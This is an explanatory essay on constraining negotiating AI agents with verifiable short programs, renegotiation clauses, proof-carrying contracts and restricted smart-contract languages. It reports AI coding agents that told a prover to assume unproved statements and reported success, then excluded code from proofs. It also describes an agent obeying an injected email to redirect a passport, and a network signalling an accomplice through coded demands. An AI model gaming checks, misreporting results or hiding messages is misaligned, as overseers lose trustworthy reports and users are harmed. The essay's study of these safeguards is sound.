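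Glass did not compare the length of the texts with their scores, but the two shortest, at three words each, came last, and Mirror won with about 60 words. Two other language models repeated all 81 decisions and agreed with the first on 79 and 78 of them, which is some evidence that readers understood the texts reliably. All the disagreements concerned borderline judgements, such as whether a strategy counts as reciprocal or rewards selfish players. A misunderstanding can hurt the strategy's author, because losing one share outweighs what the author saves by refusing to share with five recipients.

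## Can a negotiator be made provable only where it matters?

An agent may not have to make all of its code readable. In a 2012 forum exchange about whether legibility makes an agent less capable, one participant argued that the agent needs to restrict only the actions it has to coordinate with others. It can hand one decision to a simple algorithm, then return to its usual way of thinking when the deal is over or the algorithm no longer fits the situation. If the algorithm can also decide whether to cooperate with similar algorithms, choosing it commits the agent to little more than choosing a single action would.

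### A short program in front of a large one

Suppose a neural network bargains for its owner over 10 units, taking turns with an opponent to make offers. Nobody can prove much about the network. The owner therefore puts a short program between the network and the opponent, with two rules:

- If the network accepts an offer of less than 4, the program refuses the offer and demands 6.
- If the network demands more than 6, the program demands 6.

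As with Veldhuizen's filter, the opponent has to read only these lines to prove that the agent never accepts less than 4 and never demands more than 6.

Even with this proof, the network could demand only 1 unit, perhaps because the opponent talked it into doing so. It could also stay silent, so the opponent can't be sure of a deal. The owner can fix both problems with three more lines, which make the program raise any demand below 4 to 4, demand 6 if the network hasn't answered within a minute, and accept every offer of 6 or more.

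| The opponent's question | What the short program proves |
|---|---|
| **Can I get more than 6?** | No |
| **Can I be sure of getting 4?** | Yes, by offering the agent 6 |
| **Will the agent accept 5?** | Nothing |
| **Will it ask for less if I wait?** | Nothing |
| **Does it treat me as it treats others?** | Nothing |

This makes the agent do worse against some opponents. An opponent like FollowBot would have given way to a demand for 9, but now the agent gets at most 6 from it. The agent also gets nothing from an opponent that insists on 9, when it could have had 1. The agent still has more freedom than FiveBot. It can get 6 from an opponent that gives way, and it can settle for 4 with one that insists on 6, which would leave FiveBot with nothing. The network can also bluff, because the opponent knows that it can settle for 4 but not whether it will.

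The owner can still change how the agent behaves between 4 and 6 without the opponent noticing, by replacing the network. The short program limits the harm, because the opponent can always offer 6 and keep 4. But if two such agents both hold out for 6, each offers the other 4 until time runs out, and both get nothing.

### A clause for clashing demands

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the way players bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they started with. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed the idea in 2022. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give the example of two parties who would otherwise go to war over a territory. The parties could tell their representatives to hold a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals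 its chance of winning the war, so neither side is worse off and both avoid fighting.

Programs that read each other can include such a change as an extra clause. DiGiovanni and colleagues call the result a renegotiation program. It contains a default program, which can be anything, and a rule that replaces bad outcomes with better ones. If *a* is an outcome and rn(*a*) its replacement, then each player *i* must get at least as much from the replacement:

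*u*ᵢ(rn(*a*)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*a*).

The program works as follows:

1. It checks whether the opponent's program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it plays its default.
2. If so, it works out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. If both programs would replace that outcome with the same one, it plays its part in the replacement.
4. Otherwise, it does what its default would have done.

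Suppose both agents add the clause "if our demands clash, each of us takes 4". They still start by demanding 6, but a clash now gives each of them 4 instead of 0. To apply the clause, a program has to recognise it in the opponent's code and find out what both sides demand, but it doesn't have to prove anything about either network.

A player loses nothing by adding the clause, as long as opponents don't punish it for doing so. If the opponent has no such clause, or has one with a different replacement, both sides play as they would have without it. If the replacements match, both do at least as well as before.

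The players could still disagree about the replacement. Player 1 might want every clash to end in a split of 6 and 4, and player 2 in a split of 4 and 6. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program specify a set of replacements it would accept. If the two sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap.

Player 1 can safely include in its set every split that gives player 2 exactly 4 and itself at least 4, because player 2 could have had 4 by giving way. Player 2 can do the same with the roles reversed. Both sets then contain the outcome in which each player gets 4. Offering this outcome to everyone might displace a better one against some opponents, so a program can also make its set depend on the opponent's code.

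### What the clause guarantees

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players who reason in this way each get at least their lowest payoff from any efficient outcome, meaning one where neither player can gain unless the other loses. In their example, two AI assistants choose between three meeting times. One time is worth 3 to the first owner and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 and 3, and the last is worth 1 to each. Each owner is guaranteed at least 1, compared with 0 if the assistants fail to agree.

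In the ordinary demand game, this guarantee is 0, because a split of 10 and 0 is efficient. If both agents have a short program that keeps their demands between 4 and 6, the efficient splits run only from 4 and 6 to 6 and 4, and the guarantee rises to 4. The clause and the limits on demands therefore work better together than either does alone.

The theorem doesn't assume that the players reach a Nash equilibrium. Each player only has to choose the best program given its own beliefs, which may be wrong, so the result covers the incompatible demands that careful agents might make. But it does need other assumptions:

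- The players submit their programs independently, can read them exactly, and know each other's payoffs.
- They expect an opponent that won't renegotiate to treat them as it would have treated their default programs.
- They expect that offering the extra splits won't make an opponent withdraw any of its own offers.
- If adding acceptable outcomes makes no difference to their expected payoff, they add them.

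The clause can also tempt players to demand more. Suppose an opponent will demand 4 with probability *q* and 5 otherwise. A player who demands 5 always gets 5. If a clash pays *f*, a player who demands 6 averages

6*q* + *f*(1 − *q*).

Without the clause, *f* is 0, so demanding 6 is better only if *q* is above 5/6. With a fallback of 4, it is better whenever *q* is above 1/2. A fallback of 5 would make demanding 6 better for every *q* above 0, even though it looks fairer.

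An opponent who foresees this may refuse to include the clause. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore considers a condition called participation independence, under which an agent demands the same amount whether or not its opponent agrees to the clause. The short program can help ensure this by not giving the network information about whether the opponent has the clause, provided the network can't get it another way.

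But the owner may have trained a tougher network because they expected most opponents to have such clauses. The Center calls the absence of this effect foreknowledge independence, and it is undecided whether opponents should insist on it. If they should, they need to know how the owner would have built the network in a world without the clause, which they can't learn from the short program.

The Center's agenda also reports a flaw in the 2024 method, which offers the fallback to any opponent using the same method, however greedy that opponent's own set is. The opponent therefore has little to lose by becoming greedier. Offering the fallback only on certain conditions seems to solve this, but the Center still has to check the details. The agenda also questions the assumption that opponents won't punish the clause. An opponent might check only whether an agent uses such clauses, and bargain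 harder with every agent that does.

### Letting the author supply the proof

An opponent can find proofs about a five-line program without help. For a longer program, the author can write the proof and send it with the code. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) proposed this for operating systems, under the name proof-carrying code. The kernel, the core of the operating system, publishes a safety policy. To run its own code inside the kernel, an application attaches a formal proof that the code obeys the policy. The kernel checks the proof and then runs the code without further safety checks.

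The kernel doesn't have to trust the application, and it doesn't matter how the application found the proof. A bad proof fails the check, and if a change makes the code unsafe, the code no longer has a valid proof. DupocBot would benefit from the same arrangement, because checking a proof takes far less work than searching for one.

However, someone still has to produce the proof, which Necula and Lee described as the main practical difficulty. Nobody knows how to do this for a large neural network. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, avoid the problem by requiring a proof about each action rather than about the agent. The agent runs inside a program called the Airlock, which controls all its access to the outside world. With each action it requests, the agent must submit a proof that the action keeps to an agreed contract. The Airlock carries out the action only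 if the proof is valid.

In their main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract limits spending to 2,000 euros, allows only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and permits the agent to send the family's passport only to the consulate. The Airlock also holds 300 euros for the agency until the work is complete. Ciliberto and colleagues describe how an untrustworthy agent would fare:

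- It tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so there is no valid proof and the Airlock refuses.
- It requests a rating, which turns out to be 5. It asks again and gets the same recorded answer.
- It books another hotel, rated 8, for 900 euros.
- It receives an email with an instruction to send the passport to a different address. The agent tries to obey, but it can't prove that the address belongs to the consulate.
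- It claims the 300 euros too early, and the Airlock refuses until all three nights are booked and the visa has arrived.

The Airlock uses the contract and a model of what each tool can do to work out which statement the agent has to prove. It does this without detecting the commission or recognising the email as an attack. The proof must cover every result the model allows and every state the agent can't rule out. After the booking for 900 euros, for example, the agent can prove that another booking capped at 1,100 stays within the budget, but can't prove this for one capped at 1,200.

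A fixed filter, like the one that keeps demands between 4 and 6, has to determine whether each action is allowed, so its rules must be simple enough for a program to decide. If the agent instead has to supply a proof that its action complies, a clause can be any precise statement. Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the clauses hold for every agent, even a malicious one, but the parties still have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the models of the tools.

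### How much cheaper proofs have become

Such schemes are practical only if agents can produce proofs with little effort. Verified software is still rare, and *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes this to the need to write proofs by hand.

AI systems have greatly reduced that work. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), AI coding agents wrote security software and proved properties of it, while a human supervisor gave only general directions. An automatic prover confirmed 49,280 statements about the code. The supervisor spent about six hours on one encryption scheme, whereas a junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, for a comparable program and proof.

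That is a 40-fold saving, or about 20-fold counting the time spent reviewing the work and preparing instructions for the agents. Philipp offers this single comparison only as an illustration. For most of the software, the proofs showed only that the program runs without certain errors, such as reading outside a block of memory, and not that it computes the right result.

The agents also cheated. When one of them couldn't prove some statements, it told the prover to assume them and reported success. Philipp banned this, but the agent then began excluding parts of the code from the proof. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) found a similar tendency to weaken a statement or add an unsound assumption to make a proof succeed. It recommends that human experts take charge of what the proofs have to show. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026)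 makes the general point that AI has made candidate proofs easier to produce but hasn't by itself made it easier to trust them.

This kind of cheating matters less between negotiators who don't trust each other. In proof-carrying code the recipient chooses the policy, and in a proof-carrying contract the Airlock forms the statement and accepts no unproved assumptions, so the agent that writes the proof can't make its own task easier. But an easy proof doesn't help the parties if they have agreed on the wrong statement.

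### Contracts without loops

Smart contracts already separate negotiating a deal from carrying it out. They are programs on a blockchain (a shared record that many computers maintain) that can hold money and pay it out under set conditions. People or other programs can negotiate the terms elsewhere, so the contract needs only enough expressive power to carry them out.

Ethereum, a large blockchain, supports contracts written in Solidity, a general-purpose language with loops and recursion, in which a function calls itself. Users pay a fee called gas for each computing step, so no contract can run forever, but it can be hard to predict how much gas a contract will need.

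Some other languages give up this power. *Simplicity* (O'Connor, 2017) presents a language without loops or recursion, so a reader can calculate the most time and memory a program could need without running it. The language can still express any function with a finite number of possible inputs and outputs, which O'Connor believes is enough for useful contracts. It could easily express a rule that limits demands to between 4 and 6. Clarity, another restricted language, lets a reader find out in advance which functions a contract will call and what resources they will use. According to the Stacks documentation, a call therefore can't run out of gas halfway through.

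Designers disagree about whether the restriction is worthwhile. In the survey *Dissecting Smart Contract Languages* (2023), 54% of the languages could express any computation and the rest could not.

Jansen and co-authors examined how much of this power real contracts use. They analysed 53,575 contracts, with these results according to HackerNoon's *Should Smart Contracts Be Non-Turing Complete*:

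| What the contract uses | Share of contracts |
|---|---|
| **None of the features below** | 64.7% |
| **For-loops**, which usually repeat a set number of times | 24.8% |
| **Recursion** | 3.6% |
| **Other features that usually require a general-purpose language** | 6.9% |

*Debugging Smart Contract's Business Logic Using Symbolic Model-Checking* (2018) reports a smaller count, with some form of repetition in only 23% of 27,341 contracts. Even these figures may overstate the need for loops, since a programmer can use a loop where a few repeated lines would do. HackerNoon quotes Ethereum's own white paper, which reports finding only one contract that required a loop. Repeating a single line 26 times could have replaced that loop.

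The figures suggest that a restricted language is enough for most agreements people have chosen to automate. They don't show that it would be enough for bargaining, because the contracts mostly carry out terms rather than negotiate them.

### Flaws in the routine

In the 2012 exchange, the participant who had worried about lost abilities accepted that a transparent routine made sense, but was still afraid to rely on one because other agents might exploit a mistake in it. In 2016 an attacker exploited such a mistake, a flaw called reentrancy, to take money from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a contract on Ethereum. *Mind the Gap* (2019) describes how the attack led Ethereum to split into two blockchains.

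The contract paid out money before it updated its record of what it owed. On Ethereum, a payment can start a program that belongs to the recipient. The attacker's program immediately asked for another payment, and the contract paid again because its record still showed the old amount. A negotiating routine could make a similar mistake if it accepted an offer before recording that the 10 units were gone. A fast opponent could then get it to accept a second offer for the same units.

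HackerNoon blames the attack on Solidity's unrestricted power, but *Debugging Smart Contract's Business Logic Using Symbolic Model-Checking* points out that The DAO's own code used no loops or recursion. The repetition came from two contracts calling each other. Banning loops within a contract would not have prevented this, although banning calls to other contracts would have.

A combination of restricted programs can have computing power that each program lacks. *Self-Reproducing Coins as Universal Turing Machine* (2018) shows how a series of transactions can carry out any computation, even though none of the transactions contains an unbounded loop. Proving that a single transaction always ends therefore doesn't prove that the whole series will.

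### Helpers outside the routine

The same participant feared that other agents might already have created hidden helpers to search for mistakes in the routine. A helper could also do harm without finding a mistake. Suppose an agent's short program guarantees its opponent at least 4 units, and the opponent agrees to a deal. Another program belonging to the same owner could then delay delivering the 4 units or demand a fee for releasing them, and the proof about the first program would still be correct.

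Leskelä doubts that an effective agent's reasoning can be divided so neatly. In a complex world, the rest of the agent may find ways to use a trustworthy part dishonestly. For example, the network behind the short program could send an accomplice coded messages through its demands, with 5.01 meaning one thing and 5.02 another, while keeping every demand between 4 and 6.

Leskelä also considers a central arbitrator that checks whether agents intend to keep their commitments. It would have to be much more capable than the agents it judges, and it might cost more than the deals are worth. The Airlock avoids this cost because it only checks proofs and doesn't have to understand the agent. It also deals with some helpers by isolating the agent, which can reach the world only through the contract's tools. Because the Airlock sends the passport, the family never has to give its contents to the travel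 agency's agent. But the Airlock doesn't isolate the agency, which can run any number of other agents outside.

### Conduct that the proof doesn't cover

Philipp's project shows how easily people can leave something that matters out of what they ask a prover to check. In one program for secure connections, an AI agent put two pieces of data in the wrong order when calculating a key. The prover confirmed every statement it was given, but nobody had included one about the correct order. The connection seemed to start normally, but the first encrypted message failed against an independent program.

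That mistake was found in a test, but in a negotiation the other side may deliberately look for what the contract leaves out. The travel contract requires a rating of at least 7, so if the agency's partner hotel had a rating of 7, the agent could book it at an inflated price within the budget and ignore a cheaper hotel with a rating of 9. The family could add a clause about price, but it would then have to define which hotels are comparable. Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties appoint an AI model as an expert to make such judgements. The contract treats the model's answers as true, so the parties have to trust them even though nobody can prove that they are good.

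An agent can also comply with every clause by doing nothing. If the travel agent never books a hotel, it spends no money and doesn't send the passport to anyone. After 30 days the Airlock returns the 300 euros, but the family has no trip.
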